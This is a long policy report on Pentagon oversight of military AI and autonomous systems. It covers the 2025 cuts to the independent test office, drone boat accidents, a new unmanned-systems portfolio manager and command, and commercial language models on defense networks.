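Under a heading that begins "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", Hegseth barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and required models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". CDAO had 90 days to create benchmarks for model objectivity, and the under secretary for acquisition had 180 days to add "any lawful use" wording to AI contracts. The contract requirement affected the department's dealings with language model suppliers.

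Defense One (2026) interpreted the contract wording to mean that AI would have to meet only the legal standard that applies to all use of force. This goes too far for autonomous weapons, because Directive 3000.09 stayed in force and still required the senior review. A contract clause limits what a supplier can forbid, but the department can still set stricter rules for itself.

The department has a fair argument for the clause. A company that can forbid a lawful mission has some control over military operations without answering to voters, and a commander needs to know before a battle that the software will work. But a supplier's restrictions have little to do with whether its model is accurate. A model with no restrictions can still mistake a truck for a launcher, and a benchmark for political objectivity will not reveal the error. The earlier version of Responsible AI covered whether a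 system was reliable and whether people could switch it off. Hegseth did not repeal those principles in the memo, but he ordered CDAO to bring all existing AI policy into line with his directives, and the seven empty positions leave few people to defend the principles during that revision.

CDAO is also no longer the obvious office to set common test standards. A June 2026 White House order for standard methods of testing national security AI directed the defense secretary to act through the director of the NSA by early October, and gave CDAO no role. The NSA knows a great deal about protecting systems from intruders, which is a large part of making AI dependable. It has less reason to know how a tired artillery officer will respond to a false alert, so the services would still need their own trials with ordinary users.

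CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026 because President Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The department promised that existing programs would continue without interruption, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The new name does not change any AI law or regulation, as Vincent notes. But most names are gone from the office's website and Pentagon spokespeople are unwilling to describe its current structure, so outsiders cannot tell who runs the Responsible AI Division or whether anyone has filled its vacancies.

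## The independent operational test office and the cuts of 2025

A program can lose outside scrutiny even if it stays in the same organization. In May 2025, Secretary Hegseth ordered deep cuts at DOT&E, the office that oversees operational testing from outside the programs. By that autumn, it was overseeing about a third fewer programs than a year earlier.

The Senate voted 91 to 5 in 1983 to create the office, according to an August letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The director answers to the secretary but also reports to Congress, so legislators can learn about a failed test from someone other than the service that wants the weapon.

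### DOT&E's work on AI

By October 2023 DOT&E had a chief learning and artificial intelligence officer, Kristen Alexander, who presented its plans in *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). Its main guidance on testing AI, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), took effect on December 9, 2024, less than six months before the cuts. The manual assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, partly under the authority of Directive 3000.09, so it has more authority than CDAO's voluntary toolkit. DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for fiscal 2024 lists it among several new test policies, including separate manuals on software and on checking simulations.

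The test resources chapter of DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes what the department still lacks for testing AI. Testers need more expertise in software integration and data analysis to quantify the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems. Cyber test teams need people who understand how machine learning changes attack and defense. Ranges need safe areas where several unmanned systems can operate together, with instruments to record what they do. Autonomous systems also need a credible simulated range. The office also wants testers to measure the workload, fatigue and frustration of people who use AI, and notes that surveys are often the only way to do so.

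These findings are about the department's ability to test AI and include no error rate for any model. They show that DOT&E thought the work required more specialists even as it was losing its own.

### The order of May 27, 2025

Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office that slowed the fielding of weapons. He ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, Military Times reported, and to end all contractor support within seven days. After 60 days DOT&E could ask for contractors again, and the deputy secretary would review its requests. Hegseth also replaced the acting director, Raymond O'Toole, with Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official.

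The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Most of the savings had to come from contracts, because cutting 96 civilian posts would save only $24 million, even at an assumed $250,000 per post. The main contractors included the Institute for Defense Analyses and MITRE, two nonprofit research organizations that supplied much of the office's technical expertise.

DOT&E issued six rounds of layoff notices between June and October 2025, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). It closed two directorates, one of which handled policy and emerging technologies, and set up new units for cyber and space. It also lost its senior executive deputies, who ranked roughly level with two-star generals, and lower-ranking staff added the deputies' duties to their own. Rank matters in this job because getting a general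 to repeat a test usually takes persuasion.

### Counting the people and the programs

GAO's review *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 30, 2026) lists the number of authorized civilian posts in each part of the office. The totals here are sums of those figures.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
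| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other published totals differ, partly because they count different people. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian positions before the order, 106 of them filled. In 2025 a defense official counted 94 staff, including 82 civilians and 12 military personnel. GAO's table leaves out military staff, and none of these figures includes contractors. By these counts, the order cut authorized civilian posts by 76 percent (from 126 to 30) and total staff by 51 percent (from 94 to 46).

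The gap between 126 and 89 is harder to explain, since both figures are for authorized civilian posts before the cuts. Both sets of figures give the same later totals, 30 and 45, so the discrepancy probably comes from the old structure. GAO's table has no row for the directorate that handled policy and emerging technologies, which may account for some of the 37 missing posts. If so, the table understates the loss in the part of the office closest to AI.

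DOT&E's oversight list held between 237 and 266 programs from fiscal 2021 through fiscal 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The older list works out to about 3.0 programs for each of the 89 posts in May 2025, and the newer list to about 3.8 for each of the 45 posts in January 2026. In June 2025, when the number of posts was at its lowest, the newer list would have meant 5.8 programs per post.

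This ratio is only a rough measure of workload. Each calculation combines a list from one date with staffing from several months later. The posts include administrative staff, some may have been vacant, and a submarine takes more of a reviewer's time than a radio. The biggest weakness is that the ratio omits contractors, who did much of the analysis. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025) reported that Hegseth wanted to remove between 100 and 200 of them. Adding 150 contractors to the May posts gives only about 1.1 programs per person before the cuts, so workload may have increased much more than the rise from 3.0 to 3.8 suggests. The size of the increase depends on how many contractors came back. GAO found that the stoppage disrupted access to test data for about two months, which suggests that at least some support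 resumed.

A shorter list doesn't always mean weaker oversight. DOT&E told GAO it had dropped some programs because their testing was complete, the department had canceled them, or they had merged with others. In July 2025, for example, it dropped a chemical-weapons detector whose development had stabilized. In other cases, the office decided its oversight was no longer needed. POGO counts a steeper fall, from 251 programs to 152, because it includes only those whose operational testing DOT&E oversees. The figure of 173 also includes programs under live-fire oversight alone.

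### AI programs on and off the list

The law requires DOT&E to oversee major programs, but many AI tools cost too little to qualify. The office can also add a program to its oversight list because Congress or the department takes a strong interest in it, or because it provides a critical warfighting capability. A targeting map with 100,000 users could easily meet either criterion, but officials have to choose to add it, and each addition now means more work for a smaller staff.

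The list of September 30, 2025 includes several systems that use AI or are likely to. They include the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly beside crewed fighters; the Army's Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node, a ground station that gathers sensor data for targeting; and several unmanned vessels. The list also covers the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System, the planned Golden Dome missile defense, and current versions of Aegis and Patriot. An entry on the list does not mean that anyone has tested a system's AI separately from the rest of the system.

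Neither the Maven Smart System nor NGA Maven is on the list, although a public list might omit a classified program. The list also omits two other programs, even though DOT&E covered both in the same annual report. One is Air Launched Effects, a family of small drones that Army aircraft release in flight. The other is the Command Post Computing Environment, Army software that gives commanders a shared digital map. That program was on the list a year earlier. DOT&E does not give reasons in the list, but either program may have been left off because it was cancelled or had completed testing.

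DOT&E also oversees few projects in the middle tier of acquisition, a faster purchasing route. In fiscal 2024 it received $10.6 million to oversee more of them, but by February 2026 its oversight list covered 15 of roughly 110. DOT&E's action officers, who assess individual programs, told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests, but they did not name a service that had done so.

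Congress can get an independent assessment of a program that is not on the September list. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E completed two reports for Senate appropriators on one such program, the Joint Fires Network, a system for sharing targeting information. Legislators could ask for a similar report on Maven. But according to POGO, Amy Henninger, the nominee for director, declined at her confirmation hearing to promise that she would keep honoring requests from Congress to oversee particular programs.

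For AI programs that stay on the list, the reviewer's expertise matters as much as the workload. The launcher-finding tool looked far better on the test range than on a road where launchers were rare. A reviewer who understands why can insist on a test on such a road before approving the Army's test plan. Action officers told GAO that they now had more programs, programs in unfamiliar fields, or both. The land warfare area, which would presumably review the Army's munition, had 5 posts in January 2026, down from 19.

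According to the annual report, the shortage prevented DOT&E from sending anyone to observe a cyber assessment of the department's Microsoft office software in August 2025. DOT&E planned to read the testers' report instead.

### Was the office redundant?

The Pentagon argued that the cuts would remove duplication, return DOT&E to the oversight role set in law, and show greater trust in the services and combatant commands. The services' own test agencies already run the trials. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office was valuable but "burdensome", and that it might make sense to scale back its mission, which had grown over the years.

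DOT&E's own report partly supports this view. A department directive has assigned the office six programs in addition to its duty to oversee tests. One supplies software, with more than 18,000 user accounts, that planners use to choose weapons and estimate harm to civilians. This work may be valuable, but another office could do it.

Hegseth made a broader argument in November 2025, when he announced an overhaul of how the department buys weapons and said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The Predator is a fair example in support of his argument, since commanders had good reasons to fly it after DOT&E had found it deficient.

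William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, defended the office by arguing that a service's own testers may lack the power to get a fault fixed. DOT&E publishes its findings, the press reports them and Congress pays attention. The Army, for example, did not correct a danger in its Patriot missile system that operational tests had revealed before 2003. But DOT&E already existed then, so an independent office does not guarantee that anyone will act.

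DOT&E's ratings are some evidence that it does more than duplicate the services' work. In fiscal 2025 it assessed the testing behind 26 system evaluations and rated 16 adequate, 6 partly adequate and 4 inadequate, much the same proportions as in the previous nine years. If it only repeated the services' work, it would seldom find their tests inadequate. The causes included too little data and tests of versions that differed from the ones troops received. Testing a different version is an especially serious fault for AI, because every retrained model is a new version. Comparing DOT&E's verdicts with the services' own verdicts on the same systems would give stronger evidence about duplication.

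DOT&E rejected only two planning documents that year, while approving 87 test plans and 28 broader test strategies. It often attached conditions to its approval, such as testing every intended capability or testing in arctic and tropical climates. Most of its influence seems to come from those conditions and from its published findings. For an image model, a requirement to test in snow could matter more than the office's rarely used power to reject a plan.

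The harshest criticism came from Greg Zacharias, formerly DOT&E's chief scientist, who predicted that the remaining staff would "unquestionably fail at their mission". He suspected that the Pentagon wanted to field projects such as Golden Dome with fewer embarrassing tests, and summed up the approach as "No testers, no failures." Golden Dome was still on the oversight list that September, which is some evidence against his suspicion. More usefully, he said the services lacked the people to carry out the office's search for new testing methods. Established methods may be enough for a truck or a rifle, but testers are still working out how to judge a model that changes every few weeks.

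In the earlier model of fielding decisions, an independent tester raises *C*, a program office's loss if it fields a system that fails, because the failure is more likely to become public. A smaller DOT&E lowers *C* for many program offices, even though none has changed its institutional home. The effect should be strongest for offices that were close to their threshold for fielding and might otherwise have waited for another test.

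Nobody has publicly identified a system that reached troops with a fault that DOT&E would have caught before the cuts. GAO reported only a higher risk of "undocumented shortfalls". The lack of a known case offers little reassurance, because DOT&E's job included documenting such faults.

### Congress and the missing reports

On August 5, 2025, the department sent Warren an oversight list of 251 programs. Two days later, DOT&E posted a list dated July 31 that omitted 94 of them, as Breaking Defense's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (2025) reported. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross said the timing raised concerns that the department's answer to Warren had been deliberately inaccurate.

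Congress then passed Section 904 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which requires the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties and also covers money for research contractors. The section protects duties already in law, so it does little for an AI tool that DOT&E has no duty to oversee. Appropriators separately gave the office 60 days to report on how the reorganization had affected testing, but it had not reported by May 2026.

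GAO made no formal recommendations, but it asked whether Congress should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee middle-tier and classified programs. Such a requirement could bring more AI under DOT&E's oversight than Section 904 does. The Senate committee's draft defense bill would also give DOT&E new duties, covering autonomous weapons. DOT&E would need more staff for either change to have much effect.

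On July 30, 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The Pentagon said this was to strengthen operational security, according to POGO (2026). The Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal (2026) reported a more specific concern that enemies could use AI to exploit the data. This concern is reasonable in principle, since software can search decades of reports for weaknesses that recur across many weapons, but the reports had already been public for years. POGO found that the files were still on the site on August 17 for anyone who had the addresses, and has since posted its own links to them.

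Federal law requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of the annual report, and POGO argues that another statute requires the Pentagon to publish it. Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and to answer 26 questions by August 26. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) described lawmakers as still demanding answers five days after that deadline. If future reports reach only Congress, committees will still learn which systems failed, but DOT&E will lose much of the press attention that LaPlante considered a source of its power.

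## Autonomous drones: innovation offices and regular service programs

DOT&E's shortened oversight list still includes the Air Force's drone wingmen, the Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Most smaller drones cost too little to qualify for the list automatically. The Pentagon has managed many of them through offices meant to move faster than the services, and it has reorganized those offices repeatedly since 2023. Under a June 2026 order, one official sets requirements for most of these drones, approves the programs that buy them and oversees their operational tests. Secretary Hegseth now plans a military command that would link the buying of drones more closely to their use in combat.

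### The Defense Innovation Unit and Replicator

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) opened in Silicon Valley in 2015 to bring commercial technology into the armed forces. When a service or command brings it a problem, DIU picks companies and pays them to build prototypes, mostly through other transaction agreements. The military customer then decides whether to buy more. The agreement and the customer determine what testing is required.

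DIU began reporting directly to the defense secretary in 2016, moved under the research and engineering office in 2018, and returned to the secretary in 2023, an arrangement Congress then wrote into law. When its director resigned in August 2025, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, became acting director, so one official led both offices despite the legal reporting line. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms* describes quick results as one key measure of the changes Hegseth ordered for DIU and similar offices in January 2026.

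Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks gave DIU its largest job in August 2023, when she announced Replicator. She wanted troops to have thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, mainly to offset China's advantage in numbers. Hicks and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs led the group that chose the systems, DIU managed much of the work, and the services did most of the buying and testing. The services and commands also kept most decisions about use in the field.

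By August 2025 troops had received hundreds of systems, according to news reports at the time. Some of the drones were existing products, such as the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, so the difficulty of inventing new ones does not explain the whole shortfall. The delivery target measured whether factories and contracting officers did their work, but it counted a drone that gets lost when an enemy jams its signals the same as one that reaches its destination.

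### Two accidents off California

During a Navy test of drone boats near Ventura County on June 23, 2025, a support boat was towing an autonomous vessel from BlackSea Technologies when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized, and its captain went into the water. DefenseScoop reported that the Navy stopped the test early and called the Coast Guard and local harbor patrol to help with the rescue.

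A few weeks later, a drone boat stalled during another test off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit its starboard side, jumped over the deck and landed in the water. The two boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and published its account in August, citing a dozen people familiar with the program. The footage shows the moving boat approaching at high speed and hitting a wave just before the impact, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025).

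*The US unmanned naval vessel team capsized during training* (GMT8 Press, 2025), a brief summary of the reporting, attributes both accidents to a mix of software faults and human error, including lost communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. One company may build a boat and its basic controls while another writes the software that sets its course. Each part can work in its own tests, but the boat can still fail when the connection between them breaks, for example by continuing to follow an old command.

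Finding such faults is a good reason to hold trials, and it is much better to find them off California than in the Taiwan Strait. The first accident was still a failure of test safety, because a person was within reach of a vessel that could accelerate without warning. The collision also raises doubts about the design of the trials. Reuters describes the July event as a test meant to showcase the Pentagon's best drone boats, and organizers of a showcase have little reason to include the conditions in which the boats are most likely to perform badly.

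DIU, which had bought technology for the tests, paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, a supplier of autonomy software. The pause was a real consequence for the supplier, but it would be better evidence of learning if the Navy had corrected the cause of the June accident before the July test. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did. Money was not holding the effort back, since President Trump's domestic policy bill that summer included nearly $5 billion for maritime autonomous systems, according to The Independent's *The US Navy is spending millions on testing new drone technology*.

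### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

In 2025 the Pentagon passed Replicator's drone work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group with close ties to Special Operations Command. That command is a natural partner because it runs operations and buys its own specialized equipment. Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon’s New Drone Czar* describes the group's specialty as the software that lets drones work as a swarm. Replicator's counter-drone work went to an Army-led task force, JIATF-401. Federal Budget IQ's statement that Replicator shifted to JIATF-401 probably refers to this transfer.

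The group had received about $226 million when the Pentagon asked Congress for about $54 billion for it in fiscal 2027, according to Inside Government Contracts. The request is about 240 times the earlier amount. An organization growing this fast needs another organization's contracting staff, and Particle.news' *Navy Stands Up Unmanned Portfolio Office* cites a draft Navy plan to take over buying for the group. If the Navy carries out the plan, the group will develop the concepts and the Navy will sign the contracts, but forces that belong to neither may use the drones.

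Directive 3000.09 makes the head of Special Operations Command one of the officials responsible for testing autonomous weapons, so that official is responsible for testing any such weapon the group buys through the command. If the Navy buys the weapon, the duty presumably falls on the Navy secretary. Either arrangement can work, but if a weapon changes buyers halfway through development, each official may expect the other to run the trials.

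The Senate committee's defense bill, available as Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would let the group spend no more than 80 percent of its 2027 funds until the Pentagon delivers two overdue or pending reports related to the small-drone industry. If Congress granted the full request, that condition would hold back about $10.8 billion. The section that sets this condition does not tie any of the money to test results.

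### One manager for unmanned systems

On June 29, 2026, Hegseth created the post of Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for unmanned systems, under Deputy Secretary Feinberg. According to his memo, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), the portfolio includes small and medium aerial drones, most drone boats, ground robots, counter-drone systems, and the AI and swarming software that runs them. It excludes existing major programs and the Navy's medium drone ship. The director of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group now also works under the manager.

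The manager develops requirements, approves programs at their main decision points, steers their budgets and can direct the services' contracting offices. The manager also sets safety certification standards, decides when a system is ready for mass production, oversees operational tests and can halt the fielding of any system as far as the law allows. The power to halt fielding is stronger than any power CDAO has over other offices' software, and a cautious manager could use it well.

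Hegseth does not mention DOT&E in the memo. The office would still oversee any new drone program large enough to count as a major program, and it could add less expensive ones to its oversight list. But nobody outside the portfolio has to evaluate the remaining programs. The manager briefs Feinberg every quarter on "operational test outcomes", and an executive board gives advice. Its members include the service secretaries and two under secretaries, but no independent tester. The department's general counsel approves and supervises the manager's lawyers, which provides a useful outside check on legal questions but does not measure how often a drone selects the wrong target.

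The manager also controls much of the information about failures. The manager can classify information about unmanned systems and leads discussions with Congress about the portfolio. Heads of other Defense Department organizations must coordinate with the manager before discussing the systems' testing with legislators. Secrecy can keep a drone's weaknesses from an enemy, but it can also hide an embarrassing test. DOT&E's statutory reports to Congress partly guard against such concealment for the programs it covers.

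The department's staffing decisions show where it wants to move faster. Thirteen months after ordering the cuts at DOT&E, Hegseth exempted the manager's workforce from hiring freezes, layoffs and limits on contract advisers. The exemption could still help testing if the manager uses it partly to hire testers.

Hegseth also gave the manager a role in setting the rules for autonomous weapons. The under secretary for policy remains in charge of those rules but must coordinate any changes with the manager, so the official responsible for fielding drones quickly will have a say in how much review they need. Engineers who know the technology should advise on such rules. The risk is that Feinberg supervises the manager and, under the 2023 directive, can also waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon in an urgent case.

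As of early August, nobody had been named to the post, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. The Navy created its own version on August 5. In *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (2026), the Navy blames years of fragmented requirements and purchasing for slow deliveries and unclear accountability. That complaint is reasonable, because when a drone boat stalls after two companies' software stops communicating, it helps to have one official who can order both companies to fix it.

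### The Air Force's drone wingmen

The Air Force kept its Collaborative Combat Aircraft program under its own acquisition officials. The service sets the requirements and buys the aircraft, and its own test agency evaluates them under the oversight of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E).

Some of the groundwork for autonomous drones came from the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses to imitate other aircraft. A computer can fly it while a safety pilot on board watches, ready to take back control. In 2020, an AI pilot beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nothing in a simulator contest held by DARPA. However, the AI always had its opponent's exact position and took head-on shots that safety rules forbid in training.

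Learned software first flew the real X-62A in December 2022. DARPA announced in April 2024 that engineers had made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. By September 2023 the AI was dogfighting a crewed F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. The team began with defensive maneuvers before moving to offensive ones. The safety pilots did not have to take over during the dogfights, which is good evidence that learned software can follow flight-safety rules in a violent maneuver. The trials are weak evidence that it fights well, because DARPA did not announce who won. They also did not test whether the software can tell an enemy aircraft from an airliner.

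The Air Force divides the wingmen's software in two. Flight software from the aircraft's manufacturer keeps the jet stable and within its physical limits. Separate mission software sets the jet's route and how it carries out a task, such as searching an area. If the mission software commands a turn that would overstress the wings, the flight software should block it. Engineers can then retrain the mission software without having to prove again that the jet can fly.

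The aircraft and its mission software communicate through an interface whose specification the government owns. General Atomics and Anduril build the competing prototypes, while Collins Aerospace and Shield AI supply the software. Because the Air Force controls the specification, it can try one company's software on another company's jet, or replace a supplier whose product performs badly. The Maven Smart System's users have much less freedom to do this.

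This design could still have the kind of fault that affected the drone boats, which also combined onboard controls with outside autonomy software. A common interface makes the messages consistent, but testers still have to interrupt them deliberately and check how the jet responds. Leveling off when commands stop arriving may be safe over a desert but dangerous in a crowded formation.

The Air Force chose the two builders in April 2024 and began ground tests in May 2025. The General Atomics prototype first flew that August and Anduril's at the end of October, and the service later added mission software from the outside suppliers. An experimental unit in Nevada works out how ordinary squadrons would use the aircraft. Testing in this order makes faults easier to trace, because engineers can check the new software first if a problem appears in an aircraft that had already flown safely without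 it.

### Speed, cost and danger

The regular service program was not obviously slower. It flew a new jet 16 months after choosing a builder, while Replicator had delivered hundreds of small drones to troops, rather than the planned thousands, by its 24-month deadline. These milestones are not equivalent, because a prototype's first flight comes long before a squadron can use the aircraft. Still, the comparison suggests that manufacturing and integration can slow a program as much as testing can.

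The public record of testing is better for the Air Force's route. DARPA published the number of X-62A flights and described how the team changed the software, and DOT&E is responsible for an outside assessment of the wingmen. For the drone boats, the public relied on a leaked video and anonymous sources. But two accidents cannot establish that innovation offices are careless. The Navy ran those tests, and a service's own program might have had the same accidents. Comparing accident rates would also require knowing how many trips each kind of vehicle made and how difficult each trip was.

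Cheap drones may deserve less testing than jets. Let *N* be the number of vehicles, *u* the price of each and *H* the harm in one incident that hurts the wrong people. If testing reduces the share of vehicles lost to faults by *d*, and the share involved in such incidents by *h*, its benefit is

*N*(*du* + *hH*).

If testing a hypothetical fleet of 5,000 drones, at $2,000 each, reduces losses from faults by 10 percentage points, it saves $1 million of hardware. A $5 million test would therefore cost more than it saves. For 100 jets at $25 million each, the same improvement saves $250 million. Counting the harm that testing prevents can reverse the conclusion. If testing also prevents one harmful incident per 1,000 vehicles, it prevents five in the drone fleet and, on average, a tenth of one among the jets.

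Price is therefore a poor guide to danger. An unarmed $2,000 drone that takes pictures may need little more than a check that it will not fall on anyone, but an armed one that chooses its own targets could need as much scrutiny as a jet, particularly if thousands of copies run the same faulty software. *H* may be greater for a jet because it carries larger weapons, but a person is also more likely to be watching it.

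Low prices also make testing easier, so they are a better argument for repeated, realistic trials than for skipping them. If testers fly 300 cheap drones and see no dangerous failures, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below 1 percent, because a rate of 1 percent would produce at least one failure in 300 flights about 95 percent of the time. Even if every drone were destroyed, the hardware would cost $600,000. No air force could afford to risk 300 jets this way. The result would apply only to conditions like those of the test, and new software could require another round.

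### A command with "service-like authorities"

In April 2026 Hegseth told a House committee that he would soon announce a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare, one subordinate to an existing command. The portfolio manager came first, and on September 30 Hegseth announced a full Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. This command is separate from the smaller organization of the same name described in U.S. Southern Command's *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Vincent reported that Hegseth promised to "fuse procurement with operations at scale" and to move decisions and money closer to frontline units.

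Under American law, the services normally recruit, train and equip forces, and combatant commands use them. "Service-like authorities" would presumably let the new command do some of both. The main precedent is Special Operations Command, which has its own budget category and the power to buy equipment specific to its missions. The portfolio manager, by contrast, has no authority over the use of forces in operations.

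A team called Project Agincourt is designing the command. Its chief executive, Owen West, took leave as director of DIU to lead it, and its chief operating officer, Max Strasiser, is a Navy SEAL who developed unmanned systems for a special operations unit. Under the schedule in Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the team is to discuss the command's purchasing and service-like powers with Congress by December 31 and send the president a nominee for commander by January 7, 2027. The command should begin operating by October 1, 2027. Each service will also create a component command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

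The command's approved mission includes building and sustaining cheap unmanned forces and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying enemy equipment that costs more than the drones used against it. That result is relatively easy to measure. The published mission does not cover testing, and officials have not said publicly who will judge whether the command's weapons work.

The most detailed public design is a Senate proposal that predates Hegseth's announcement. Under Section 917 of the committee's bill, the president "may" create a similar command for robotic and autonomous systems, though the Arms Control Association described the provision as a mandate. The commander would be the "principal operational test and evaluation functional authority" for all such programs, with power to write test plans, choose ranges and decide whether a system is effective. A headquarters under the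 same commander would generate the requirements.

| Program or office | Requirements | Purchasing | Operational testing | Independent tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | Air Force | Air Force | Air Force test agency | DOT&E |
| Portfolio manager, June 2026 | Manager | Manager approves programs and directs service contracts | Manager oversees | None named |
| Robotics command in the Senate bill | Headquarters under the commander | Commander, within limits | Commander | DOT&E, for programs on its list |
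| Autonomous Warfare Command | Not announced | Under discussion with Congress | Not announced | None named |

The Senate's limits on purchasing would still allow large orders. A contract for experiments, prototypes or initial fielding could not exceed $20 million, but that would buy 10,000 drones at $2,000 each. The cap does not apply to equipment from fixed-price catalogs that the services have already set up. A catalog can be a reasonable check, but it is a weak one if the services mainly negotiate prices instead of testing what they list.

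The bill would preserve DOT&E's oversight of programs on its list. It would also require the secretary to report each year on how well the commander performs as a tester and whether to adjust the exception for major programs. Congress could use those reports to give DOT&E more or less work.

### When the buyer is also the tester and the user

Supporters of a single command point to the pace of recent wars. In *Wicker Helping Military Embrace 21st Century Warfare*, Wicker cites uncrewed vessels that struck targets, cleared mines from the Strait of Hormuz and carried out a rescue. Hegseth argues that Ukraine succeeded through a system built to adapt, not through one type of drone. If an enemy changes its jamming every few weeks, a unit that can report the problem, get new software and try again within days will learn far more than one that waits a year for a formal test report. The Army's 18th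 Airborne Corps improved Maven in much this way.

A stronger version of the argument considers who suffers when a drone fails. A purchasing office in Washington may lose little if it fields a bad weapon, but a command whose own troops depend on that weapon has more to lose. The command's *C* in the earlier model of fielding decisions is therefore higher, and it should want better tests. An official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* said the Senate committee wanted the command to have guardrails as well as authority.

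This works best for failures that the command's own people notice. Operators will complain quickly if a drone crashes on takeoff or misses an enemy vehicle in front of them. They may never learn that it hit a civilian truck 20 miles away, and the people in the truck have no say in the next requirement. A commander who set the requirement, bought the drone and declared it effective would also have to admit several mistakes at once to withdraw it. Section 917 calls the commander's test reports "independent" without specifying from whom. They would be independent of the services but not of the organization that wants the drones.

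Outside testers have no stake in the program, and once they record a fault, a commander or legislator can ask why it has not been fixed. Their testing does not guarantee a repair, as the Patriot case showed.

The Air & Space Forces Association's *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision* (2026) also objects to the command, arguing that the people who develop crewed aircraft should develop drones alongside them, so that the two work together from the start. It quotes David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, who warns that a separate command would create gaps in control, which he calls "vulnerabilities". The association promotes the Air Force, which could lose programs and money to the new command, but its argument also has some merit for testing. A robotics command could show that its drones work well with one another and still miss a dangerous interaction with another service's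 fighters, like the one between Patriot batteries and Navy jets in Iraq. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, objects that combatant commands are expensive and tend to keep seeking more responsibilities.

The command could run its own quick trials and change its software weekly, while DOT&E examined and made the final judgment on the most dangerous weapons, including any family of armed drones that selects its own targets. Reviewing families instead of individual models would also suit an office with 45 civilian posts. The Office of Senator Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) describes a bill that would direct DOT&E to test military AI realistically before fielding and keep monitoring it as conditions change. The Senate committee's defense bill includes both Section 917 and DOT&E tests of autonomous weapons, so legislators would need to decide how the office and the new commander divide the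 work.

Congress has not yet decided whether to create a combatant command for unmanned systems. DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026) highlighted the plan's special test powers when the Senate committee released it in June, but the House bill has no provision for a command. A House amendment addresses a different gap by calling for policy on AI that recommends targets or influences decisions to use force, which could cover software like the Maven map.

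If Congress does not pass legislation, West and Strasiser wrote, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." Most cheap drones fall outside DOT&E's legal duties, so Hegseth could probably let the command run their operational tests without a vote in Congress. He would also have to decide who is responsible for testing the autonomous weapons among them, because the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 does not give that duty to an ordinary combatant command, even one that buys weapons the way a military service does.

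## Commercial language models on Pentagon networks

Companies built the drones and targeting software described so far, but those systems had owners inside the government. Language models, which learn patterns from enormous collections of text and use them to write answers, are developed mainly for civilian customers by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, which attach conditions to their use. By the time a military office buys one, the developer has already tested it, usually for other purposes.

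### From four agreements to two million users

In July 2025 the Defense Department signed other transaction agreements for prototypes with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each had a ceiling of $200 million, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). In December the department opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial models. The site ran on Google's Gemini at first, according to Constantin's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026).

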